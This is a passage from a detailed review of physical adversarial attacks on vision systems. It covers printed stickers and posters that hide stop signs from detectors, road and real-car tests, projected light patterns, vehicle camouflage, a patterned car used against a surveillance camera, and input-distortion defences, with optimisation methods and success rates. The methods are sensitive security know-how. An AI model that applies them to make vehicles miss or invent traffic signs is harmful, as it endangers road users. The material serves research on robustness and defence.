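Later evidence only partly supports the point about cropping. Eykholt's group repeated the test of the abstract stickers with roughly random crops that contained most of the sign. The imprecise crops made it harder to produce the label the attackers had chosen, which appeared 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. But the classifiers still gave a wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

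An attacker needs only one pattern that fools the network consistently across views, even if most patterns don't. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) searches for these unusual patterns. Athalye and colleagues' turtle kept a wrong label from nearly every side, but the camera stayed at roughly the same distance and the network was a classifier, not a detector.

Lu and colleagues said that there was no evidence yet of a physical object that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune. They called the search for a pattern that could do so an important technical challenge. They thought it more likely that a pattern would fool a detector only occasionally, under the right circumstances.

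### The sceptics build a pattern

Two months later, three of the four researchers produced the missing evidence themselves. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the corners of the sign in every frame so that software could paint the same pattern $\mathcal{T}$ onto all the signs in the correct perspective. They then minimized

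$$\Phi(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{b}\,\phi_i(b),$$

where $\phi_i(b)$ is the stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gives to box $b$ in frame $i$. The formula uses the highest score in each frame because one confident box is enough for the detector to report a sign. Averaging over the frames does the same job as EOT's random distortions, but with real camera positions. Twelve of the videos supplied frames for computing the pattern, and the researchers kept ten for checking it.

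Hiding the sign in new videos took a large and obvious change, unlike the single-image attacks described earlier. The same was true of a face detector. A small perturbation computed from 60 images of one face hid the face in all 60, but the detector found it in 16 of 20 test images from another video because the perturbation had overfitted to the views used to make it. With a large perturbation, the detector found the face in only one of those 20.

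Fooling the detector with a real sign was harder still. The researchers printed three patterns that had worked digitally, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed it while driving past. With one of the two milder patterns, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 121 of 185 frames (65%), compared with 109 of 187 (58%) for an ordinary sign nearby. With the most extreme pattern, it detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for the ordinary sign. The ordinary sign was only two thirds as wide and so harder to detect from far away, which means the comparison probably understates the effect of the attack.

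The totals combine conditions with very different results. The table shows how often the detectors found the most extreme pattern, which the researchers printed in a darker and a brighter version. It omits the brighter version against the sky, where Faster R-CNN missed the ordinary sign in most frames.

| Print and background | Distance | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO | Ordinary sign, Faster R-CNN |
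|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, trees | Far | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Dark, trees | Medium | 4 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Dark, trees | Near | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Bright, trees | Far | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Bright, trees | Medium | 1 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Bright, trees | Near | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Dark, sky | Far | 14 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
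| Dark, sky | Medium | 3 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Dark, sky | Near | 26 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

Faster R-CNN missed the bright version against trees in all but one frame. It almost always detected the dark version against the sky from close up. The researchers suspected that poor contrast with the trees helped the pattern. If people also have trouble seeing the sign because of that contrast, it is more camouflage than an adversarial example.

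The attack also transferred only partly to YOLO, which detected the most extreme pattern in 105 of the 209 frames. There are no YOLO figures for the ordinary sign, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to the attack. In the researchers' statistical analysis of their digital and physical tests, the choice of detector predicted the outcome better than any other factor, including distance.

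They also tried to confine the pattern to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would, and mostly failed. They thought the need for such large changes indicated that the way detectors predict boxes acts as a natural defence.

### Stickers and posters that hide a sign

Later in December 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, described a video in which YOLO detected a stop sign with stickers on it only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake safely. The note gave no success rate and left most of the method for a later paper.

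That paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, reports that in early attempts the pattern stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture. The researchers therefore placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimization, and minimized the highest stop-sign probability among the 1,805 boxes that YOLO v2 considers. They also penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, because pixelated patterns lost their effect as the camera moved away. Coarse patterns outlast fine ones in the linear example above for much the same reason.

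The researchers filmed each sign from 9 metres away until it left the picture. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They had computed the patterns for YOLO v2 only.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

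These results are evidence that a sticker can hide a sign from a detector, at least over short distances. They are weaker evidence of transfer, because the Faster R-CNN program reported only objects detected with at least 80% confidence and the paper gives no detection rates for an unaltered sign. The detector might have missed an unaltered sign in some of these frames too. The researchers left tests from moving vehicles to future work.

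### ShapeShifter's drives

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) gave the clearest early result from a moving car. It adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. The step that discards overlapping regions has no usable gradient, so at each iteration the researchers ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and optimised the perturbation to make the second stage classify all of them as the target. They changed only the red part of the stop sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

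The researchers photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions like those in the earlier classifier tests. The detector labeled the sign designed to look like a person as a person in 87% of the photographs, and gave "stop sign" as its top answer in only one. A sign designed to pass for a sports ball got its target label in 40% of the photographs, although the detector failed to read it as a stop sign in 93%. Fainter patterns did much worse, and the faint version of the "person" sign got its target label in only 13%.

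For the road test, the researchers put each altered sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards them from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h. The table shows Faster R-CNN's output for the altered sign in each frame.

| Attacker's goal | Frames | Stop sign | Another object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

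The detector recognized an altered sign in one of 1,217 frames. It found the real sign in every frame, so distance and blur can't explain the failures. A majority vote over recent frames, which Lu and colleagues had proposed in July, would not have helped. The signs were less reliable as targeted attacks, because the detector found nothing more often than it found the object the attacker had chosen.

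ShapeShifter thus produced the kind of pattern that Lu and colleagues had found no evidence for, but under favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues had full access to the detector, drove slowly and reported one video for each sign. The signs mostly failed to fool seven other detectors tested on the indoor photographs. Six of the seven found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign designed to cause any error, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" sign worked better against some models, one of which found a stop sign in only one photograph.

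### From missed frames to a missed sign

A car can still stop for a sign that its detector misses in many frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed attacks at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often the detectors found the sign in each part of the approach. They then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign at the same rates, and whose software also tracked objects from frame to frame, planned its route and controlled its speed.

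The tests covered five combinations of published attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed. The attacks succeeded on an average of about 45% of individual frames, but the car never ran the stop sign, because they mostly failed at the distances where it had to start braking. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. With one of the attacks, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracking software registered it in time for the car to stop.

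The success rates on individual frames were also misleading. The highest, 71.2% for RP2 against YOLO v2, is an average over the whole approach, but YOLO v2 did not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The unaltered sign's "success rate" would be 66.4% if calculated the same way from the published detection rates.

An attacker can also take the rest of the car into account. When Wang and colleagues designed attacks around the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size during the approach, the rate of stop-sign violations in the simulation rose by around 70%.

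Several of the same researchers then tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They drove four recent models from leading brands past stop signs and speed limit signs at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the attack patterns on public detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked in all three runs. The original papers on these attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models.

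One possible reason is that cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still reacted to the sign when they passed the place where it had been. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could recognize it, whereas someone who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack works at each with probability $x$, the chances of success are

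$$x^m \;\text{for hiding a sign}, \qquad 1-(1-x)^m \;\text{for a false sign}.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, these are 3% and 97%. The formulas assume the moments are independent, but neighbouring views are similar, so the real difference is probably smaller.

Memory can't fully explain the failures. The fourth car showed no sign of remembering stop signs after they disappeared, yet all six attacks on it failed. The patterns may have transferred badly.

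False signs have done better on commercial cars, as the formulas would predict. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports test drives past objects designed to make two commercial systems display a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. The attack succeeded in 97% of all runs.

### Why not just cover the sign?

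The patterns that fool detectors are usually easy to see, which also raises doubt about whether an attacker would use them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing ones anyway.

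The tests on real cars make this objection stronger. An altered sign may have to fool a car throughout its approach, which a bag over the sign would do easily. A car may also detect an altered sign by comparing the outputs of two of its own models. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compared a detector with a network that outlines objects, and report that this exposed a printed attack on traffic signs in real time. The comparison would not expose a covered sign, because neither model would find anything.

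The usual argument for altering a stop sign rather than removing or covering it is that an altered sign can stay in place longer. Human drivers would notice a missing or covered sign and might report it, but they can still read and obey one with stickers on it. Eykholt's group shaped its stickers like graffiti because people expect graffiti on signs and ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and may be easier to deny, but they found no realistic case in which the attacker needs a change that nobody can see.

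The strength of this reply depends on how inconspicuous a working pattern can be. Chen and colleagues admit that people would probably notice the ShapeShifter signs, though they would still recognise them as stop signs. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) reports that visible patterns still fooled sign classifiers more often than inconspicuous ones when a camera moved towards printed signs. The graffiti argument also depends on how people react, but the experiments with those stickers tested only networks.

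The objection is weaker when the attacker wants a car to detect something that isn't there. Knocking over a sign can't do that, and a picture of a real stop sign would be obvious to everyone. ShapeShifter suggests attaching a pattern to a street light or a rubbish bin, where it might pass for art, like Brown and colleagues' patch. In preliminary tests by Eykholt's group, stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. A single false detection would be enough to fool a car that remembers every sign it detects.

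## From which distances, angles and lighting does a physical attack work?

In the 2023 simulations of a braking car, published attacks fooled the detectors in many frames but never made the car run a stop sign, because they mostly failed at the distances where the car had to start braking. A single success rate for the car's whole approach to the sign doesn't show at which distances an attack fails.

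Different attacks also fail at different distances. Besides driving commercial cars past altered signs, Wang and colleagues printed three attacks meant to hide a stop sign and tested each outdoors on the research detector from its original paper. The attacks were RP2 (the sticker method described above), SIB (from 2019) and FTE (from 2022). The table shows how often the detector missed the sign.

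| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5 to 10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10 to 15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15 to 20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20 to 25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

RP2 and FTE have similar averages, but RP2 mostly fails within 15 metres, while FTE mostly fails between 10 and 20.

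### The operational envelope and attack gain

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, call the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed attack works its operational envelope. Let $\theta$ describe one set of conditions, such as the camera's position, direction and zoom, and let $\Theta$ be all the conditions of interest. If $S(\theta)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is

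$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}.$$

An attacker can't adjust a printed attack for each camera position. Researchers can't test every position, so they group similar views and measure the success rate in each group.

A high success rate can also come from views in which the model would have failed anyway. Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the failure rate without the attack, and call the difference the attack gain. For a group of views $B$, it is

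$$\mathrm{AG}(B) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adv}}(B) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{benign}}(B),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, calculated once for the altered object and once for the unaltered one.

RP2's success beyond 20 metres is probably an example of such failures, because the detector it attacked, YOLO v2, missed even an unaltered stop sign at that distance in the 2023 braking study. If it did so here too, the attack gain beyond 20 metres was zero. Only the closer distances then count, and RP2's average success over them was 35.3% instead of 56.8%. This correction matters less for targeted attacks, because a model rarely gives an unaltered object the particular wrong label the attacker chose.

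### Printed patches on seven objects

Yuan and Zhang designed patches to make a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, give a chosen wrong label. They attached the printed patches to three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They then took about 300 photographs of each object from different positions, and the attack succeeded in 45.26% of them.

They also tested two ways of predicting these results without printing anything. The usual method warps a flat image of the patch to suit the camera angle and pastes it onto a picture of the object. Their own system, AdvScene, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from ordinary photographs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders the result from any position. The table compares the success rates, with angles measured from head-on.

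| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
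| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Within a metre, real patches almost never worked from a steep angle, although tests with a pasted patch predicted success in 59.85% of views. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting can preserve the patch's front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when viewed from the side.

Between 1 and 3 metres, however, the patches worked slightly more often at angles beyond 45° than from the front. The table combines seven objects of different sizes, and the close, steep views may show different objects from the more distant ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 0.19% and 66.89% is due to distance.

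Averages can also make the prediction methods look more accurate than they are. Yuan and Zhang score each method by subtracting its error in predicting the success rate from 100%, which gives AdvScene 99.30% overall and the pasted patch 93.54%. But the pasted patch was wrong by almost 60 percentage points in one group of views. AdvScene overestimated success by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres, which smaller underestimates helped offset in the total. Yuan and Zhang therefore based their later conclusions on near and medium distances.

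### Moving the camera in reconstructed scenes

With a reconstructed scene, researchers can test far more positions than they could photograph. Yuan and Zhang used 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from many sides, and 28 from Waymo's recordings of real driving. They designed each patch from one starting view, then kept it fixed. They varied nine camera settings, including direction, position and zoom, and rendered 2,457 views per scene.

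Targeted attacks on the CO3D objects worked best near the starting view and became much less successful as the camera moved or turned away. Untargeted attacks and attacks that hid an object from a detector worked over a wider range but also weakened. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference, because it rotates the picture without shrinking or squeezing the patch. Zooming out reduced success because it left fewer pixels to show the pattern.

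Yuan and Zhang varied the settings one at a time, so these results don't show what happens when a patch is far away, seen from the side and near the edge of the picture at once. These conditions often occur together for a camera on a moving car.

In the driving scenes, the attacks on road signs worked over an uneven range of viewpoints around the starting view. A roadside sign is already at an angle to the camera in that view, so moving the camera one way makes the angle steeper and moving it the other way makes it shallower. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, also failed to detect the same altered signs under different conditions. An attack that looks equally effective against both detectors in one image may therefore work against each during different parts of a drive.

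Larger patches succeeded more often, but patches of every size were less effective at some distances and at steep angles. Round and square patches worked over similar ranges of distance and angle.

Patches also worked poorly on other objects of the same kind. When patches designed for one object, such as a book, were tested on similar objects in other scenes, the target label appeared hardly more often than without a patch. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker had less of this problem, probably because they optimized it over many photographs instead of one.

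### Which preparations widen the envelope?

Patches made without EOT, the method of optimizing for random distortions, were almost never robust to a change of view. Optimizing with mild distortions helped only slightly. The standard setting considerably widened the range of views over which the patches worked. It used eight random versions of the picture at each step, rotated by up to 20° either way and scaled to between 0.7 and 1.25 times the original size. Doubling the number of versions and allowing rotations of up to 30° brought no consistent further gain.

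Most of the improvement came from optimizing for geometric changes, such as rotation, rescaling and perspective. Optimizing for these alone worked about as well as using the full set when the viewing angle changed, but the full set worked over a somewhat wider range of distances. Optimizing only for blur, noise and compression, or only for a low-resolution camera, left the success rate near zero in most views. These results fit the explanation that a change of view defeats a pattern largely by misaligning it.

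Yuan and Zhang found that changing the strength of the penalty for unprintable colours, which RP2 also uses, hardly affected the envelope. But they tested this in rendered scenes, which don't reproduce a printer's colour errors, so the test could not show whether the penalty helps a printed patch. A penalty for large pixel changes also had little effect on the envelope, which suggests that an attacker can make a patch somewhat less conspicuous without restricting where it works.

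None of these experiments varied the lighting of the scene. Yuan and Zhang randomly changed brightness, contrast and colour while designing the patches, but varied only the camera's position and settings when testing the finished patches.

### A model car in strong, normal and low light

Lou and colleagues tested physical attacks under different lighting on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They covered the model with printed stickers, using their own camouflage (R-PGA) and five earlier designs. They took about 1,200 photographs of each design, from all sides and at 20 to 50 centimetres, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized car.

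The table shows the average precision of the detector YOLOv3. This measure combines the share of cars the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1, so a high score means the camouflage failed.

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9091 | 0.9134 | 0.9169 |
| DTA | 0.7872 | 0.8035 | 0.9074 |
| ACTIVE | 0.3466 | 0.2425 | 0.3958 |
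| GCAC | 0.6354 | 0.2345 | 0.8151 |
| GRAC | 0.6144 | 0.4502 | 0.8163 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.3611 | 0.2212 | 0.4534 |
| R-PGA | 0.3034 | 0.1849 | 0.3637 |

The detector found the plain car equally well in all three conditions, so the changes in the other rows come from the camouflage. GCAC and ACTIVE were almost equally effective in normal light, but in low light GCAC barely worked, while ACTIVE kept most of its effect.

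These results also qualify the earlier finding that brightness matters little. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, changed the brightness of finished image files, which scales or shifts the recorded colours. Real low light can also add camera noise and reduce the difference between neighbouring colours. Lou and colleagues did not measure which of these effects weakened the camouflage, and they tested three light levels without isolating the effects of shadows, glare or coloured light.

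Simulating light while designing the camouflage seems to help but doesn't guarantee success. R-PGA did best in all three conditions. In simulated tests with six detectors, removing its ability to relight the car raised the detectors' average precision from 0.0677 to 0.1261, more than removing either of its other two main components. But GRAC also modelled how light interacts with the vehicle, and its camouflage failed in low light as badly as GCAC's. ACTIVE did nearly as well as R-PGA in low light, although Lou and colleagues list it among methods concerned with viewpoint and realistic rendering rather than changes in lighting.

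### Patterns made of light

An attacker can also project a pattern onto an object instead of printing it. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) tried to make one faint projection work from many directions. They photographed each scene from 18 positions under several projected test patterns, built a 3D simulation from the photographs, and optimized the final pattern for all 18 positions together. They then photographed the result from 20 new positions.

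Across five scenes and three classifiers, the projection produced a wrong label in 74.89% of cases and the attacker's chosen label in 32.00%. An earlier method that also used one pattern for all three classifiers, but optimized it for a single viewpoint, had rates of 56.89% and 18.78%.

A separate experiment in three other scenes changed only the number of positions used in the optimization.

| Positions | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Average colour change |
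|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% | 1.53 |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% | 1.56 |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% | 1.59 |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% | 1.62 |

The last column gives the colour change for the untargeted attack on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Covering more positions required a stronger pattern, as expected from the earlier calculation for unrelated views, but the increase was small. The camera positions were fairly close together, so a pattern that worked from one probably helped at its neighbours. For an envelope, one of the objects in the main test, the new positions were all 63 to 75 centimetres away and at most 57° to either side.

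The untargeted rates may overstate the effect of the projection. Han and colleagues treated the label a classifier gave most often under plain grey light as the correct one. If the classifier gave a different label from some positions even without the attack, those positions could count as successes. Subtracting the error rate under grey light would give the increase in errors due to the attack. They also designed the pattern using the same three classifiers they tested it on, so the results don't show how it would affect an unfamiliar model.

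The method also requires the object to stay still from the first photograph to the final projection, because even a slight movement misaligns the pattern. Preparing an attack on one scene takes about 45 minutes to an hour. Dark surfaces absorb too much of the projected light, and plants with dense leaves are hard to reconstruct. The tests did not compare different levels of room light, but brighter surroundings would probably weaken the attack because they add light to the object without strengthening the pattern.

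### How much does an unfamiliar model matter?

Liu and colleagues think that realistic rendering and EOT have largely solved the problem of changing viewpoints and lighting, and that the main obstacle now is poor transfer to unfamiliar models. GCAC and GRAC fail in low light, which suggests that this is too optimistic about viewing conditions, at least for some methods. But there is good evidence that an attack's success depends heavily on which model it targets.

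Lou and colleagues' simulated tests separate the two effects because they used the same cars, camera positions and weather for every detector. R-PGA, designed for YOLOv3, reduced that detector's average precision from 0.5251 to 0.0227. It was almost as damaging to YOLOX, a related detector, which fell from 0.7395 to 0.0325. The drop was much smaller for GLIP and DINO, which Lou and colleagues describe as vision foundation models. GLIP fell from 0.9387 to 0.6749 and DINO from 0.8993 to 0.7421. A camouflage that works over a wide range of views against one detector can therefore have only a modest effect on another in the same views.

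When Wang and colleagues tested their three printed stop-sign attacks on six other detectors, the average success rate fell by less, from 63.8% on the original detectors to 39.1%. Both figures cover distances up to 30 metres and include any frames in which the detector would have missed an unaltered sign.

### From the detector to the whole car

Commercial systems can add a further obstacle by remembering signs. The formulas given earlier for hiding a sign and inventing a false one assumed the same success rate at every moment. Wang and colleagues' full version allows the rate to change with distance. If $f_i$ is the success rate in distance range $i$, the chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach is

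$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance over which the car could detect the sign, $n$ is the number of equal ranges, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is how long the system must see a sign to remember it. The exponent is the number of chances the car has to remember the sign in each range.

For example, a car driving at 48 km/h that needs half a second per recognition attempt makes one attempt every 6.7 metres, or about 0.75 per five-metre range. RP2 succeeds only 10.0% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, which alone limits its overall chance of success to $0.10^{0.75}$, or about 18%. Including the other ranges reduces it to about 2%. SIB, which has no such weak range, would have a chance of about 50%.

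Wang and colleagues averaged this calculation over three speeds and over memory times of up to one second. The table compares the results with the plain success rates and the tests on real cars. The last column counts combinations of car and research detector, each tested in three runs.

| Attack | Original detector | Six other detectors | Original, with memory | Others, with memory | Real cars, stop signs |
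|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 42.6% | 6.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 4 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 38.9% | 45.1% | 12.4% | 1 of 4 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 35.7% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 0 of 4 |
| Average | 63.8% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 2 of 12 |

With memory included, RP2 and FTE do better on unfamiliar detectors than on the ones they were designed for. This may be because the figures for unfamiliar detectors are averages over six models. If RP2 had performed equally on all six, its lower success rates would have given a result below 6.6%, so it probably hid the sign consistently from one or two of them and rarely from the rest. On real cars, every attack likewise worked either in all three runs or in none.

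The formula counts the attack as a failure if the car registers the sign at any time before passing it, even too late to brake. This suits the study, where the researchers judged success by whether the car's dashboard displayed the sign in time, but it would underestimate the danger to a car that has to stop by itself.

The results from real cars don't establish that memory protected them. Wang and colleagues' overall success rate of 6.67% includes 18 combinations with speed limit signs, all of which failed. For stop signs alone, the rate was 2 in 12, or 17%, slightly higher than the 12.6% the formula predicts for unfamiliar detectors. Of the two cars tested with stop signs, the attacks fooled only the one that remembers them, though this may reflect a difference between the cars' detectors.

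The cars recognized the unaltered signs in every run, so distance and light did not prevent recognition. The cars could not have relied on maps, because the researchers had put the signs up temporarily on the roof of a car park. But the tests can't fully separate the effect of attacking an unfamiliar model from that of the car's other software. Doing so would require a pattern designed for the car's own detector, which manufacturers keep secret.

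Published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. The original paper on FTE had reported an average rate of 89.8%, but it failed against every car. RP2, with a reported rate of 18.9%, fooled one car in all three runs. Success against one product is also weak evidence about others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving, using altered speed limit signs.

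These losses should affect false signs much less, because one detection is enough. Wang and colleagues transferred two versions of SIB to the six other detectors and allowed for memory. The version that hid a sign succeeded 12.4% of the time, and the version that created a false one succeeded 64.2%. The team did not test false signs on the real cars.

All the drives took place on sunny afternoons, with the light kept between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Testing each car took more than two hours even with only three runs per sign, and Wang and colleagues noted that the light would have changed during a much longer test. The study therefore provides little evidence of how these attacks work at dusk, in rain or under street lamps.

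### A patterned car and a surveillance camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen publicly tested noRecognition for the first time. The project designs patterns to stop surveillance software from recognizing people and vehicles. TechSpot reported that Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern was effective. The pattern is meant to defeat only automatic recognition, so the camera still records the car and a person watching the footage can see it.

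A demonstration with one car and one camera shows at most that the attack works under some conditions. Measuring its operational envelope requires repeating the drive at different distances, angles and times of day, and finding the attack gain requires the same drives with an unwrapped Yaris. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that the project's own material gives little explanation of how or why the patterns work. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) reports promising results from tests of 31 million patterns, but also "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

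Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that beating a single model was a solved problem, and that the search was now for one pattern that works against many. Someone wearing an adversarial pattern in public needs it to work against many models because the cameras along a street may run different software, and the wearer can't change patterns for each one.

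## Can distorting the input protect a classifier?

Cropping, compression and slight changes of scale undo many ordinary adversarial examples, so distorting every image before labelling it might protect a classifier. In November 2017, two groups reported large gains from this idea. By February 2018, other researchers had reduced the accuracy of both defences to zero.

### The proposals of 2017

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five distortions on ImageNet photographs:

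- Cropping takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, enlarges them to full size and averages the network's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction leaves only eight levels for each colour.
- JPEG compression uses a quality setting of 75.
- Total variation minimization keeps a random half of the pixel values and builds the smoothest image that fits them.
- Quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of unaltered photographs, chosen from a collection of a million, so none of the attacker's pixels remain.

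Four standard attacks fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image. Averaging over crops restored its accuracy to 40–60%, compared with 76% on unaltered images. Smoothing and quilting restored it to 30–40%.

Retraining the networks on distorted images helped more. The best combination, which used the Inception-v4 network, was 75.1% accurate on clean images and at least 70.4% accurate under each attack. However, the attacker in that test computed the perturbations on a different network. When the attacker had the weights of the retrained network but still didn't know about the distortion, accuracy under attack was 41% to 50% with cropping and 31% to 40% with quilting.

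In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence that needs no retraining. It resizes each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a blank background 331 pixels wide. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

The table shows Inception v3's accuracy on images it classified correctly before the attack. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and designed each perturbation to work for 21 fixed combinations.

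| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker prepared for 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 2 grey levels | 33.2% | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, 10 grey levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

As in the printed-photograph experiments, the most finely tuned attacks lost the most effectiveness. When Xie and colleagues randomly changed the brightness instead, accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack rose only to 34.5%. This supports the earlier evidence that perturbations withstand changes in brightness better than changes in scale and position.

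Xie and colleagues combined their defence with a network trained on attacked images and entered the combined system in a competition at the NIPS 2017 conference. It came second among 107 defences with a score of 0.924, while the same kind of network without random distortion scored 0.773. They did not test an attacker who prepared for all 12,528 combinations, because they considered such preparation "computationally impossible".

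### Patterns that already withstand a change of view

A month later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* reported the test described earlier. Halving and restoring the resolution, or total variation smoothing, undid small perturbations made for single images but not large patterns made for many views. The table gives the results for each stop sign and adds the printed signs, showing the number of images in which Faster R-CNN still detected the attacked object.

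| Attack | Images | No distortion | Halved and restored | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each image | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Many views, first stop sign | 110 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Many views, second stop sign | 110 | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| Many views, third stop sign | 40 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First sign, printed | 185 | 121 | 118 | 116 |
| Second sign, printed | 201 | 86 | 84 | 88 |
| Third sign, printed | 209 | 78 | 72 | 85 |

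The researchers had not designed the many-view patterns to withstand either distortion. Making a pattern work at many distances was apparently enough preparation.

The distortions made no consistent difference for the printed signs. Across all three signs, the detector found the sign in 285 of 595 frames without distortion, 274 after the change of resolution and 289 after smoothing. Printing and filming had probably already removed most of the fine detail that either distortion could remove.

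### How attackers recover the gradient

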